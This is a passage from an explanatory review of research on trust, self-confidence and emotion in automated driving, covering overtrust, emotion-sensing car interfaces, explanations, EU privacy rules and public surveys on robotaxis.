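"Confidence" has three meanings in research on automated driving. The first is feeling assured by the car as a passenger. In a study by Avetisyan and colleagues, this feeling mediated about 47% of the effect of performance on trust, though it overlaps with trust itself. The second is self-confidence, a driver's confidence in their own driving. The third is a person's certainty that their opinion of the car is correct, whether that opinion is favorable or unfavorable.

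Feeling confident in a car makes people more willing to let it drive, while self-confidence gives them a reason to drive themselves. Being sure of one's opinion does not favour either choice, but it makes mistakes harder to notice, because a driver who is certain that her car will stop for a parked lorry sees no need to check.

In the Ulm study, people who felt able to handle tasks in general were less anxious, and less anxious people trusted the system more. But confidence in doing the specific task the machine would take over seems to be linked to lower trust. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, cite studies in which more self-confident people trusted automation less and preferred to keep control.

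### Trusting the machine more than oneself

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray studied self-confidence using a simulated pasteurisation plant, which people could run manually or hand over to three automatic controllers. They proposed that people tend to use automation when they trust it more than themselves, and otherwise work manually. A driver who trusts an automated system may therefore still switch it off if she is more confident in her own driving, while a tired driver may use a system she doubts because she trusts herself even less.

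Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, modelled how operators' use of the controllers changed over time. A simplified version of such a model is:

use now = (a × previous use) + b × (trust − self-confidence) + personal bias

Suppose a driver rates both her trust in driver assistance and her confidence in her own driving at 7 out of 10, and uses the system for 50% of her motorway driving. Let a be 0.5, b be 5 and her bias be 25. The system then brakes for no reason, and her trust falls to 4. Her use drops to 35% on the next trip and 27.5% on the second, and eventually settles at 20%. If she had also made a bad lane change that lowered her self-confidence to 4, her use would have stayed at 50%.

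Lee's model accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers. Habit probably explains some of that, because models of this type use earlier behaviour to predict later behaviour. The percentages therefore don't measure how much the gap between trust and self-confidence matters by itself.

Operators were also much readier to take control than to give it up, and too much self-confidence can be as harmful as too much trust in the machine. *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) reports that operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances made manual control difficult, very few switched to automatic, and some kept working by hand until the plant failed catastrophically.

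*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) provides evidence against Lee and Moray's rule. Eighty students judged from the length of bars on a screen whether products were faulty. The researchers set the difficulty so that an unaided student would be right about 80% of the time, and gave each student an automated aid that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. Students who trusted their aid more relied on it more, but their self-confidence made no detectable difference. Students with the better aid had about as much confidence in their own decisions as trust in the aid, even though it outperformed them. Those with the worse aid still let it influence them, although they would have done better to ignore it.

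The difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. The students saw the aid's advice before making the decision themselves, so they could combine it with their own judgment. Lee's operators had to choose between manual and automatic control for each part of the plant. A driver who switches on driver assistance makes a choice more like the operators', so the rule may apply better to her than to someone responding to a warning light. A robotaxi passenger can't take over. If the rule applies to her, she compares the robotaxi with a taxi driver, or with her own driving if she has a car at home.

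### Does a good mood increase trust?

Some of the best evidence that happiness increases trust in automation comes from an experiment the psychologist Stephanie Merritt published in 2011. She showed people film clips to put them in a good or bad mood, then had them screen X-ray images with the help of a fictitious automated aid. At five points she measured how much they trusted, liked and relied on the aid, and how accurate they thought they and the aid were.

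Happiness increased both trust and liking throughout the task. Early on, only liking predicted how much people relied on the aid, while later trust did. People's estimates of the aid's accuracy and of their own had no significant direct effect on reliance at any point. This is further evidence against Lee and Moray's rule, since believing oneself accurate is close to self-confidence.

Merritt manipulated mood, so her experiment is better evidence about cause than a survey would be. But she did not manipulate liking, so something else may have made people both like the aid and rely on it early on. The effect of mood also did not reappear in a similar experiment by Shirase, whose dissertation Merritt supervised.

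Any effect of mood on trust may be strongest at first. Stokes, Lyons and colleagues (2010), in *Accounting for the human in cyberspace*, found that mood affected trust most when people first encountered an automated system and less as they used it. This fits the affect infusion model. In Merritt's experiment the effect did not fade, but one session may have been too short for people to form a settled opinion of the aid.

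Other results suggest that a bad mood doesn't always reduce trust. In Tislar, Sterkenburg and colleagues' *How Emotions Influence Trust in Online Transactions Using New Technology*, 44 students watched a happy, sad or neutral film clip and then shopped on a mock website. For a $10 item, five of the 15 students in each of the happy and sad groups chose an unfamiliar payment service, compared with two of the 14 in the neutral group. The clips did change the students' moods, but the difference in choices could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.39 by an exact test). The unfamiliar service also offered a 10% discount, so students may have chosen it for the lower price rather than because they trusted it.

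In the Stanford smart-speaker experiment, too, both good and bad moods sometimes increased trust. According to Stanford News (2020), trust depended most on how well people thought the technology performed.

Studies that only measure mood are harder to interpret, because cheerful people may differ from others in many ways. Chung and Yang surveyed 130 people, who then searched drone photographs for threats with an automated detector that was right 62% to 70% of the time. People who felt more positive beforehand tended to be those whose trust fluctuated most, rather than those who trusted the detector most. But Chung and Yang compared 28 traits, so a few differences could have arisen by chance.

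The source of a feeling may affect trust more than whether the feeling is pleasant. Xu (2016), in *Affective Process in Multi-User Interaction and Trust in Shared Technology*, found that moods unrelated to the task had no significant overall effect on trust in the technology, but feelings about the task itself helped to explain trust. Merritt's result may therefore not apply to a passenger whose good mood comes from the ride.

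### Happy drivers who noticed less

Happiness may make drivers less attentive without making them trust the car more. *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents*, the simulator experiment with 48 students and two talking robots, provides some evidence of this. The researchers paused each drive twice and asked students what they could see, what was happening and what would happen next. Students in the happy group gave much worse answers than the others but did not trust the system more.

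| | Happy group | Angry group | Neutral group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness before the writing task | 3.9 | not reported | 4.6 |
| Happiness after the writing task | 4.4 | not reported | 3.9 |
| Happiness after the drives | 3.3 | not reported | 3.9 |
| Trust in automation | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Score for awareness of the situation | 52% | 72% | 71% |

The researchers suggest that happiness broadens attention or leaves less capacity for careful thought, so happy drivers miss details. But the happy group was only about half a point happier than the neutral group when it started driving, and was less happy by the end. We don't know how happy these students were when the researchers tested their awareness. With 16 people in each group, the happy group may also have included more unobservant drivers by chance.

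The paper's conclusion that emotional trust requires both a happy driver and a reliable robot is also too strong. The conclusion rests on one item, about "emotional investment" in the working relationship, which happy students rated 2.9 for the reliable robot and 2.3 for the unreliable one. On the full emotional trust scale, the combination of happiness and reliability had no significant effect (p = 0.24).

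The students noticed that one robot was worse, rating it less intelligent (3.4 against 3.8 out of 5), but they followed both robots' requests about equally often. This may have been sensible, because the unreliable robot's mistakes were often about details. For example, it might warn of rain when there was fog, and taking the wheel would still be reasonable.

### Trust that carries no information

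A good mood unrelated to the car increases trust in both good and bad systems. Suppose one driver-assistance system handles 95 of every 100 motorway merges without help and another handles 70, and drivers estimate 85 for the first and 70 for the second. If cheerful music raises both estimates by 10, drivers no longer undertrust the first system, but they now overtrust the second because they expect it to handle 80 merges.

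A good mood may not always increase trust. innovations-report's *People Sometimes Less Trusting When in A Good Mood* describes five experiments with students by Robert Lount. A good mood made people more trusting of a stranger they were already inclined to trust, but could make them less trusting if they had reason to be suspicious. If the same is true of cars, a cheerful driver might respond more strongly to first impressions, such as a smart dashboard or a clumsy start. That would help her trust the car the right amount only if those impressions were a good guide to how it drives.

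Feelings caused by the car's own driving are some evidence of how safe it is, but a driver can easily read too much into them. If a system fails dangerously on an average of one trip in 100, about 37% of drivers will complete 100 trips without seeing it fail (0.99^100). They will probably feel assured, and nothing in their own experience will contradict that. Pooled crash records are much more informative about rare failures than one person's trips.

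Lowering people's trust in automated systems can improve how well they use them. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports a study in which gamers who had first received negative information about automated systems performed better with them, because their trust became more appropriate. The same information would presumably worsen the performance of people who already trusted the systems too little.

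### Overtrust in driver assistance

Crash investigations suggest that some drivers trust driver assistance too much. In April 2024 the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed an investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. It had identified 467 crashes that fitted certain patterns, including 211 in which the front of the car hit another vehicle or an obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to respond. NHTSA concluded that drivers expected more of Autopilot than it could do.

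In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds responsible for a 2019 crash in Florida that killed a 22-year-old woman. The driver had Autopilot on and was reaching for his dropped phone. He testified that he had expected the system to help if he made a mistake. This clearly describes overtrust, though he had an obvious motive to blame the system.

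Neither the investigation nor the verdict shows how common overtrust is. Drivers also use their phones in cars without driver assistance, and crash counts leave out the trips on which a driver looked away without crashing.

Experiments provide better evidence that people watch a system less when they trust it more. Lee's operators checked controllers more often when they distrusted them. *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* cites a simulator study in which ten minutes of highly automated driving increased drivers' trust, and they then glanced at the road less and spent more time on other activities. In the barricade experiment by Nkusi and colleagues, drivers used to a nearly perfect system reacted more slowly, which fits the same pattern.

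Tang and colleagues' study of 30 young men, also from 2026, is less clear. It measured their initial trust by questionnaire, then inferred their situational trust from eye movements and braking. The delay in braking with driver assistance was 0.6 seconds longer for each standard deviation increase in a man's trust in other people (p = 0.035). Tang and colleagues call this "social complacency" and suggest the more trusting men treated the system as a teammate and left the work to it.

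This is weak evidence of overtrust in the car. These men initially trusted the automation less than the others did, and men who initially trusted it more lost slightly less time, if anything (a correlation of −0.27, not significant). The link between trusting people and braking late was one of many the researchers tested, and it was not significant when they used ranks instead of raw scores (0.34). All the men also did the tasks in the same order, with driver assistance last.

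The published averages imply that, with driver assistance on, they braked for roughly three of the five real hazards and about five of the 15 harmless events. The missed hazards might reflect too much trust in the system, but the needless braking seems to reflect too little. Failing to brake might also have been a reasonable risk, because the scoring penalised needless braking.

### The driver and the passenger

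Feeling too confident in a self-driving car is most dangerous for drivers who have to supervise it. Safety depends partly on their attention, which can weaken during a pleasant, uneventful drive when they no longer expect to need it. Drivers who are also out of practice may rely on the car even more, because they have lost confidence in their own driving as their trust in the car has grown.

A robotaxi passenger has little to supervise, so she can relax during the ride with little risk. But too much confidence can still lead her to choose unsafe rides, such as getting into a robotaxi during a flood because her last ten trips went well. She could also get used to relaxing in robotaxis and then do the same when driving her own car with driver assistance on.

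The table shows what each feeling makes more likely, depending on how reliable the system is in the current conditions. These are tendencies, since an uneasy person may still trust a car and ride in it.

| | High reliability | Low reliability |
|---|---|---|
| **Assured** | Well-placed trust. A passenger can relax, but a driver using driver assistance must still watch the road. | Overtrust. A driver may notice a failure too late, and a passenger may take a ride she should refuse. |
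| **Uneasy** | Undertrust. A driver may leave a useful system off, and a passenger may refuse a safe ride or spend it worrying. | Well-placed caution. A driver stays ready or drives herself, and a passenger travels another way. |

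## Designing interfaces that respond to feelings

A car that could tell what its occupants felt might drive more gently for a nervous passenger, or remind an overconfident driver to watch the road. Engineers are trying to detect feelings from faces, body sensors and people's own words. The results so far are poor for faces and mixed for body sensors. The evidence is better that gentler driving and timely explanations raise comfort or trust, though they do not always reduce anxiety.

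### Reading fear from a face

For *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025) put 32 people in a simulator in Leuven, Belgium, that moved with the car on the screen. In each run the car took a bend and braked at a stop sign. It drove either calmly or more dynamically, with less time to spare, and in some runs a pedestrian crossed in front of it. Participants turned a knob throughout to show how comfortable they were, while a webcam filmed their faces and electrodes on their fingers measured skin conductance.

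The researchers ran emotion-recognition software on usable recordings of 24 people in the most uncomfortable condition, the dynamic drive with the pedestrian. Fifteen showed no facial reaction. Of the nine who reacted, eight looked happy and four looked surprised, with some showing both. Fear was no one's dominant expression.

In earlier tests the software had sometimes mistaken fear for sadness or surprise. But the researchers watched the videos themselves and found no visible reactions that the software had missed. People who felt unsafe mostly kept a straight face. The smiles usually came after the pedestrian had crossed, perhaps out of relief, and a system that treated them as approval would learn to brake harder.

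Real danger might produce clearer expressions, since these participants knew they were in a simulator. Some also wore eye-tracking glasses that hid part of their faces. However, an earlier simulator study that van Elburg and colleagues cite had much the same result. About 94% of its roughly 31,000 images of passengers' faces were neutral, and none showed fear.

Surprise may be easier to detect. In *Typology of Behavioral and Emotional Reactions to Uncomfortable Automated Driving Operations*, Beggiato, Hollander and colleagues (2024) had 74 people answer emails in a simulated Level 3 car. The car approached a stationary lorry too fast, braked late and stopped three metres behind it. Surprise was the only emotion that clearly changed in people's faces, and the size of the change depended on what they did.

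| Reaction | Share of people | Time spent looking ahead | Rise in surprise (0–100 scale) | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not notice | 9% | 0% | not measured | 89% |
| Checked quickly | 15% | 10% | 4.8 | 83% |
| Stopped work and watched | 30% | 21% | 9.7 | 80% |
| Took over at the last moment | 31% | 45% | 9.2 | 64% |
| Took over early | 15% | 64% | 3.8 | 72% |

A calm face can therefore mean opposite things. People who glanced up briefly were relying on the car and people who took over early had decided not to, but both groups showed little surprise. The seven people who noticed nothing would also have looked completely relaxed on camera. They ended up with the most trust, although they had started at the same level (58%) as those who grabbed the wheel at the last moment.

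### What heart rate and sweat can show

People can't consciously control the part of the nervous system that activates sweat glands, so skin conductance is harder to hide than a facial expression. But it measures only arousal, which can be as high in excitement as in fear. A passenger's skin conductance may rise because the car has swerved, because she feels sick, or because she is watching a tense football match on her phone. Heart rate has the same limitation.

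The laboratory study by Avetisyan and colleagues measured both heart rate and skin response. Average heart rate was higher during the failed robotaxi ride than during the smooth one (p = 0.019), which may reflect stress or just mental effort. Average skin response did not differ detectably (p = 0.479), even though participants rated themselves much more anxious after the failed ride. They were watching recordings at a desk, and a car that jolted them might have produced a clearer response. In the moving simulator in Leuven, skin conductance differed between the calm and dynamic drives.

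Avetisyan and colleagues also divided each ride into 10-second segments and compared people who had received warnings about self-driving cars with people who had received reassurance. They interpreted a rise in heart rate at one point as a breach of trust and a fall at another as recalibration. With more than 80 segments in the failed ride, about four would differ by chance. They report that skin responses differed between the groups in most segments of that ride, yet the groups' averages did not differ detectably (p = 0.618). These results are hard to reconcile unless the segment tests treated repeated readings from one person as readings from different people.

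A car may not need body signals to detect discomfort, even where those signals do follow it. Van Elburg and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the position of the comfort knob from the car's motion, from skin conductance or from both. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within one point for ratings in the middle of the scale, or within two points for ratings at the ends.

| Information given to the network | Average error, out of 10 | Correct predictions |
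|---|---|---|
| Car's acceleration | 1.33 | 63% |
| Skin conductance | 1.66 | 56% |
| Both | 1.35 | 65% |

Adding skin conductance to motion data barely changed how well the network predicted discomfort, even for people whose data it had not trained on. However, every drive in a given style used the same recorded motion, so the network could have learned which moments of that one route people disliked. Motion would probably predict discomfort less well on an unfamiliar road. Motion also can't show which of two passengers in the same car is more upset.

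### Estimating trust and intentions

Other researchers have tried to estimate trust itself. The simulator study by Bhalla and colleagues produced TRUCE-AV, a public dataset that combines participants' ratings of trust and discomfort with their heart rates, gaze direction and software estimates of their facial emotions. The best model estimated trust on a ten-point scale with 94% accuracy.

This figure probably exaggerates how well the model would work on a new passenger. Each example covered ten seconds of readings and began a tenth of a second after the one before, so neighbouring examples shared 99% of their readings. Bhalla and colleagues also filled in trust between ratings with straight lines, which turned 527 ratings into roughly 400,000 examples. They trained the models on four-fifths of these and tested them on the rest, but they do not report keeping each person's data on one side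 of that split. If the same person's data appeared on both sides, a model could score well by matching nearly identical moments from the same face.

The models did much worse on discomfort, explaining at most 17% of its variation. Since discomfort and trust were strongly correlated, this is another reason to doubt the 94%.

Even an accurate detector would raise many false alarms, because passengers are calm for most of a ride. Suppose a passenger is frightened for 2% of a ride, and a detector catches 80% of those moments but goes off in 10% of calm ones. In 1,000 moments, it would correctly flag 16 frightened ones and wrongly flag 98 calm ones, so only 14% of its alarms would be right. A car that asked "Are you all right?" at every alarm would soon annoy passengers.

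A system could also use what passengers say. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?*, collected 1,120 descriptions of car journeys from 226 adults and trained a language model to infer each passenger's condition, urgency and tolerance of risk. The model then chose a destination and a conservative, standard or aggressive driving style. In one example, when a woman complained of nausea, the model chose conservative driving and a safe place to stop.

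The system chose the right driving style in 85% of the test cases. But its input was written text, not video or sound, and the text often revealed the answer. Average accuracy for destination and style rose from 59% to 83% when the researchers added a summary of the scene. The summary for the nauseous woman states that she has severe motion sickness, which a real car would have to work out. Luo and colleagues have not tested the system with passengers, and they warn that misreading someone could lead to dangerous driving.

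### Driving more gently

Designers can change how the car drives without detecting anyone's feelings. In the Leuven simulator, people found calm driving more comfortable than dynamic driving, especially when a pedestrian was crossing. The pedestrian had no significant effect on people's lowest comfort ratings when the car drove calmly, but doubled the drop in comfort when it drove dynamically, even though the car moved exactly as it did on an empty road. People were apparently reacting to what would happen if the car failed to stop. Some said that seeing it brake in good time for the pedestrian had increased their trust.

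Very cautious driving could also cause problems. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles*, had 13 people supervise a simulated car that drove normally, aggressively or hesitantly. Aggressive driving lowered trust (p < 0.01) and made people much less comfortable. Hesitant driving, with early braking and long stops, had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.77), but a study this small could easily have missed one. The aggressive car also hit the kerb and overshot corners, so people were judging its mistakes as well as its style.

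Li and colleagues also recorded eye movements and brain activity, and suggest that the two driving styles cause different kinds of distrust. During the hesitant drive, for instance, people made an average of 201 long fixations, compared with 115 during the normal one. The difference could be a sign of doubt, or it could mean only that the hesitant drive lasted longer, since the car stopped and crept more on the same route.

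Expectations also affect how driving feels. Before the last runs in Leuven, the researchers falsely told participants that the car might now hit the pedestrian. One participant then found the dynamic style more aggressive than before and was surprised to learn that nothing had changed.

### What to explain, and when

Explanations can change those expectations. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) tested spoken messages in a simulated car that braked automatically while a person drove. Some drivers heard what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), and some heard both.

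Drivers preferred hearing only the reason for the car's action, and they drove better with that message than with one that only described the action, which led to poor driving. Hearing both led to the safest driving but also to more negative feelings. A designer who judged the messages only by how drivers felt would therefore not have chosen the safest one.

The timing of a car's explanations also matters. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) compared four versions of a simulated automated car. One gave no explanation, one explained its actions beforehand, one explained them afterwards, and one explained its plan and let the driver approve or refuse it. Drivers trusted the car more and preferred it more strongly when it explained its actions beforehand. Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, concludes in the University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate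 with drivers* that explanations build trust only if they come before the action.

Yet the four versions did not differ detectably in anxiety. Trust rose without any measurable calming, which weakens the case for the theory that explanations build trust by calming people. The earlier Stanford dissertation *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving* describes two simulator experiments with voice alerts and two experiments on public roads with a visual display. In these, advance alerts did reduce anxiety, and increased alertness, trust and the sense of control. People may have more anxiety to relieve on a real road, but that would not explain the effect in the simulator.

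Explanations can also lower trust. *Information vs situation* (Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano, 2025) summarises a 2020 experiment by Taehyun Ha and colleagues that compared no explanation, a simple explanation and one that gave a cause for the car's action. When the situation seemed safe, trust was highest with the causal explanation and lowest with none. When it seemed risky, the order was reversed. Perhaps explaining a dangerous moment in detail draws attention to the danger.

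Language models now let a car answer questions instead of playing fixed messages. *ChatGPT on the Road* (2025) compares a scripted voice assistant with one that drivers could talk to freely. The conversational assistant scored much higher on affective trust, which is based on feeling (3.77 against 2.63, p = 0.001). The difference in cognitive trust, which is based on judgements such as whether the assistant is competent, was small and could be due to chance (4.82 against 4.64).

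These ratings were of the assistant, not of a self-driving car. If the pattern carried over, a pleasant voice could make passengers feel closer to a car without giving them any better reason to rely on it. *The Agent Is Not Your Driver* (2026) examines the gap between how capable an assistant seems and what it can do. The experiment with talking robots suggests a related risk, since happy students noticed less of what was happening on the road.

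### How much to show

Tanevska and colleagues varied how much information a car's display showed in an online experiment with 206 licensed drivers. Half saw a simple display with navigation and speed, while the others saw everything the car was processing and its recommended action. All viewed still images of two trips. In one, another car cut in dangerously on a motorway. In the other, the car slowed to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street for no visible reason, and a school then appeared from behind some trees.

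The detailed display increased trust slightly on the motorway, with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.17. If we paired every person who saw the detailed display with every person who saw the simple one, the percentage of pairs in which the detailed-display viewer gave the higher rating would be 17 points greater than the percentage in which the simple-display viewer did. The detailed display had its largest effect on comfort when the suburban car slowed down (0.28). This makes sense because people could see for themselves why the car braked on the motorway, but only the detailed display showed why the suburban car slowed down near the hidden school.

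The average gains in comfort, 0.13 on each trip, are less certain. The published p-values are consistent with one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement. Neither gain would be significant in an ordinary two-sided test.

Participants also chose what they would do at each point, from checking their phones to taking the wheel. The detailed display made almost no difference to these choices, but the type of road had a large effect, with people keeping much more control on the motorway. Their trust was steadier from one trip to the other (a correlation of 0.62) than their willingness to hand over control (0.34). A display that improves trust may therefore do little to change reliance, at least when people are only imagining the trip.

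There may be no single right amount of information for a car to give its passengers. In a workshop held before the study, some of the 11 participants wanted the car to communicate only in emergencies, while others wanted to be able to check at any time how it was interpreting the scene. Some suggested a display with an adjustable level of detail, which would let anxious passengers ask for more information without the car having to guess that they were anxious.

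### Buttons and human operators

The simulator in Leuven had a large red emergency stop button. No participant pressed it or mentioned wanting to. Its presence might still have reassured them, but the experiment can't show whether it did because every participant had one. An easy way to test this would be to give the button to a randomly chosen half of the participants.

Being able to refuse the car's plan is another form of control, but it did not detectably reduce anxiety in Du and colleagues' experiment. Having to approve each manoeuvre takes effort, and a passenger who doesn't know whether a lane change is safe may not want to decide.

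Giving passengers control can also create danger. In the experiment by Beggiato and colleagues, 46% of people took over even though the car could always have stopped by itself. One of them pressed the brake and the accelerator together and hit the lorry. For a robotaxi, a button to request a stop somewhere safe would probably be better than pedals. Passengers must also be able to find the button. Deng and He describe how Deng panicked in a slow robotaxi and could not see an emergency button.

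Contact with a human operator has even less evidence behind it. In the failed ride that Avetisyan and colleagues showed, wrong guidance from the remote support team contributed to the failure. Among people who had received reassuring information beforehand, heart rates stayed high while the car hesitated at a closed lane, until a support call acknowledged the problem. When a support vehicle later approached, their heart rates fell, but those of people who had received warnings rose. Seeing help arrive may comfort some passengers but convince others that something is badly wrong.

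### Matching the remedy to the feeling

Anxiety, hostility and unwarranted confidence probably need different remedies. The table shows how much of this researchers have tested.

| Feeling | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Notice before the car acts | Tested, with mixed results. The Stanford experiments found less anxiety, but Du and colleagues found no difference. |
| Anxiety | A way to refuse or stop | Partly tested. Approval of the car's plans did not detectably reduce anxiety. The benefit of a stop button is inferred. |
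| Hostility | Admitting an error and giving its cause | Inferred from what anger and contempt are about. |
| Unwarranted confidence | Showing the car's limits | Tested on drivers who may have to take over, but not on robotaxi passengers. |

Avetisyan and colleagues recommend reducing hostility and anxiety with clear explanations and, where appropriate, user control, but their experiment tested neither. Several things went wrong at once in the failed ride, so there is no way to tell how much hostility the missing explanation caused.

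Admitting an error might work better on anger than on contempt. An honest account with an apology shows an angry passenger that the company accepts responsibility. But telling a contemptuous passenger that the car misread traffic cones would only confirm her low opinion of the company, and she might need evidence that the fault had been fixed. Researchers could test this by showing all participants the same failed ride and randomly varying whether a message admits the error, explains it or describes the repair.

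There is better evidence for showing drivers the car's limits. In 2013, Tove Helldin and colleagues had 59 people use a simulated automated car in snow and gave some of them a display showing how uncertain it was that the car could keep driving itself. Those with the display trusted the car less and took control faster when they needed to. They also spent more time looking away from the road, presumably because they could see from the display when they could do so. This is close to ideal calibration, but it depends on the display being accurate. The barricade experiment by Nkusi and colleagues had a similar result, though its drivers learned the system's limits by encountering them rather than from a display.

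### When soothing hides a fault

A car that detects fear and responds with soft music or a reassuring voice may be calming someone who is right to be afraid. If a robotaxi is driving towards a flooded underpass, for example, the passenger's fear is a useful warning, and soothing her might stop her from calling for help. The company would benefit from calming passengers whether or not their fear is justified, since relaxed customers are more likely to book another ride.

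This objection mostly does not apply to gentle driving. Braking earlier makes people more comfortable by leaving a larger margin for error, so it improves safety as well as comfort, while a soothing voice changes only how people feel.

One reply is that displays and messages should follow the car's actual uncertainty, whatever the passenger feels. If the car's sensors are working normally and it has slowed for a hidden school, it can give the reason. If it cannot reliably determine whether the road is passable, it should report that, slow down and contact an operator, even if the passenger is happily watching a film. On this view, the finding that causal explanations lower trust in risky situations need not count against them, because an accurate display should lower trust when the risk is real.

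However, a car can't display uncertainty about an obstacle it has not detected, such as the overturned lorry that the car missed in the crash video from the 2022 online experiment. The passenger may be the only one who has noticed the obstacle, so their alarm should be treated as evidence about the road as well as a problem to solve, and should prompt a second check by the car or a person. If the car acted on every jump in heart rate, false alarms would cause many unnecessary checks. A button press or a spoken request is a much clearer signal.

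Automated driving systems make many slightly uncertain estimates, and a passenger told about every one might become anxious during a perfectly safe ride, or stop listening. Designers have to choose a threshold for reporting uncertainty, and it should depend on what the person can do. A driver who may have to take over needs early warning of even small uncertainties, while a robotaxi passenger mainly needs to know about those that might change her decision to stay in the car.

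### The privacy cost of sensing

Emotion sensing requires a car to collect data that many people would rather keep private. After simulated trips, participants in Bhalla and colleagues' study rated their acceptance of a system that processes emotions at 3.24 out of 5 on average, and of one that adapts to emotions at 3.15. Opinions varied widely, and the participants may have been more accepting than most people because they had volunteered to have their faces and heart rates recorded. A robotaxi company could learn which passengers cry on the way home and where it picked them up, and could be tempted to use this information for advertising.

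The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, restricts some of these uses. It defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as faces, voices or heartbeats. Since February 2025 the Act has banned it in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A taxi company therefore can't use a camera to check whether its drivers seem cheerful, but it can check whether they are falling asleep, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state and not an emotion.

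The ban does not cover passengers. The Act classes emotion recognition used on them as high-risk, so it must meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight, and companies must tell people when they are using it. The high-risk requirements were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. Applying them inside a car is also complicated, because vehicles have their own safety legislation.

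A text-based system like the one Luo and colleagues built would mostly fall outside the definition, since text is not biometric data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would still apply. It gives extra protection to health information, which heart-rate records can reveal, and companies usually need explicit consent to use this information. That consent means little, though, if passengers have to give it in order to ride.

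Designers can avoid most of these problems by predicting discomfort from the car's braking and cornering. In the Leuven experiment, this worked about as well as adding a skin sensor, and it requires no information about the passenger.

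## Public willingness to ride and policies to raise it

Most Americans do not want to ride in a self-driving car. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May survey of 1,112 US citizens, 55% said they probably or definitely would not want to, 32% said they would, and 4% already had. People who have ridden in one are far more comfortable with the idea than people who haven't. Taking a ride might therefore make others more comfortable, but people who are already comfortable are also more likely to take one.

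### What people say about riding

The largest recent survey, the Transportation Heartbeat of America, covered 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, report that 81% knew about robotaxi services but only about 7% had ridden in a self-driving car. AAA, an American motoring organisation, surveys drivers every year about their fear of self-driving vehicles. Puma, in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, reports the results of the January 2025 survey of 888 drivers.

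British people seem at least as reluctant. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, published in November 2026, found them the most wary of the eight nationalities. In a survey of 1,053 Londoners commissioned by the Greater London Authority, 42% opposed robotaxis in the city and 29% supported them (*Autonomous Vehicles Polling*, 2026).

| People and date | Answer | Share | Source |
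|---|---|---|---|
| US drivers, January 2025 | Afraid to ride | 61% | Puma |
| | Would not choose a robotaxi | 53% | |
| | Would trust the car | 13% | |
| US adults, February and March 2026 | Comfortable riding alone | 25% | Batur and Pendyala |
| US citizens, May 2026 | Worried about the use of driverless cars | 69% | YouGov |
| | Would feel unsafe as a passenger | 61% | |
| Londoners, June 2026 | Likely to use a robotaxi | 29% | GLA |
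| British people, November 2026 | Uneasy about driverless cars | 73% | YouGov |

In these answers, "afraid" names an emotion and "would trust" describes an attitude, and one person can have both. According to KQAK's *AAA*, 26% of drivers were unsure, which brings the afraid, unsure and trusting groups to exactly 100%, so someone who trusted the car but felt nervous about getting in had to go into one group. It would also be wrong to say that 87% of drivers distrust the cars, because that figure includes the unsure. Journalists also change the wording, as when F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) describes AAA's 61% as "nervous", a much milder word than "afraid".

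People can be uncomfortable with self-driving cars for reasons other than fear of a crash. Only 16% of Americans would be comfortable sharing one with strangers, compared with 25% riding alone, and the difference has nothing to do with how the car drives. People can also refuse to ride without being afraid. In a YouGov poll of 1,000 British adults in October 2025, 85% would choose a taxi with a human driver even if a driverless one were equally cheap and convenient. Some of them may like having a driver, or want drivers to keep their jobs. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that British people fear job losses most about driverless cars. But when the GLA let Londoners pick up to three concerns from a list, fewer chose job losses (25%) than the car's response to unexpected situations (48%) or collisions (41%).

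People can also consider robotaxis safer than other transport in one respect and less safe in another. The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 Los Angeles County residents between February and May 2026. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that 21% of women considered robotaxis safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for services such as Uber. But 9% of all respondents considered robotaxis safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any form of transport surveyed.

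### Which way opinion is moving

In AAA's surveys, the share of drivers afraid of self-driving cars rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, according to Automotive Fleet, then fell to 66% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. The drop from 2024 to 2025 could be due to chance if the 2024 survey was about the same size as the 2025 one.

The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on a separate annual survey. Drivers became less comfortable with fully automated robotaxis over those years, even as the services spread, but they increasingly preferred and trusted Level 2 driver assistance. This combination is a safety concern because Level 2 systems, unlike robotaxis, still need a driver to supervise them.

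Enthusiasm for driverless cars may have grown more recently. The share of Americans who were enthusiastic about them rose from 25% in September 2025, in YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025), to 32% in May 2026. Sampling error would not usually produce a rise this large, but two surveys are too few to establish a trend.

### How far the record justifies fear

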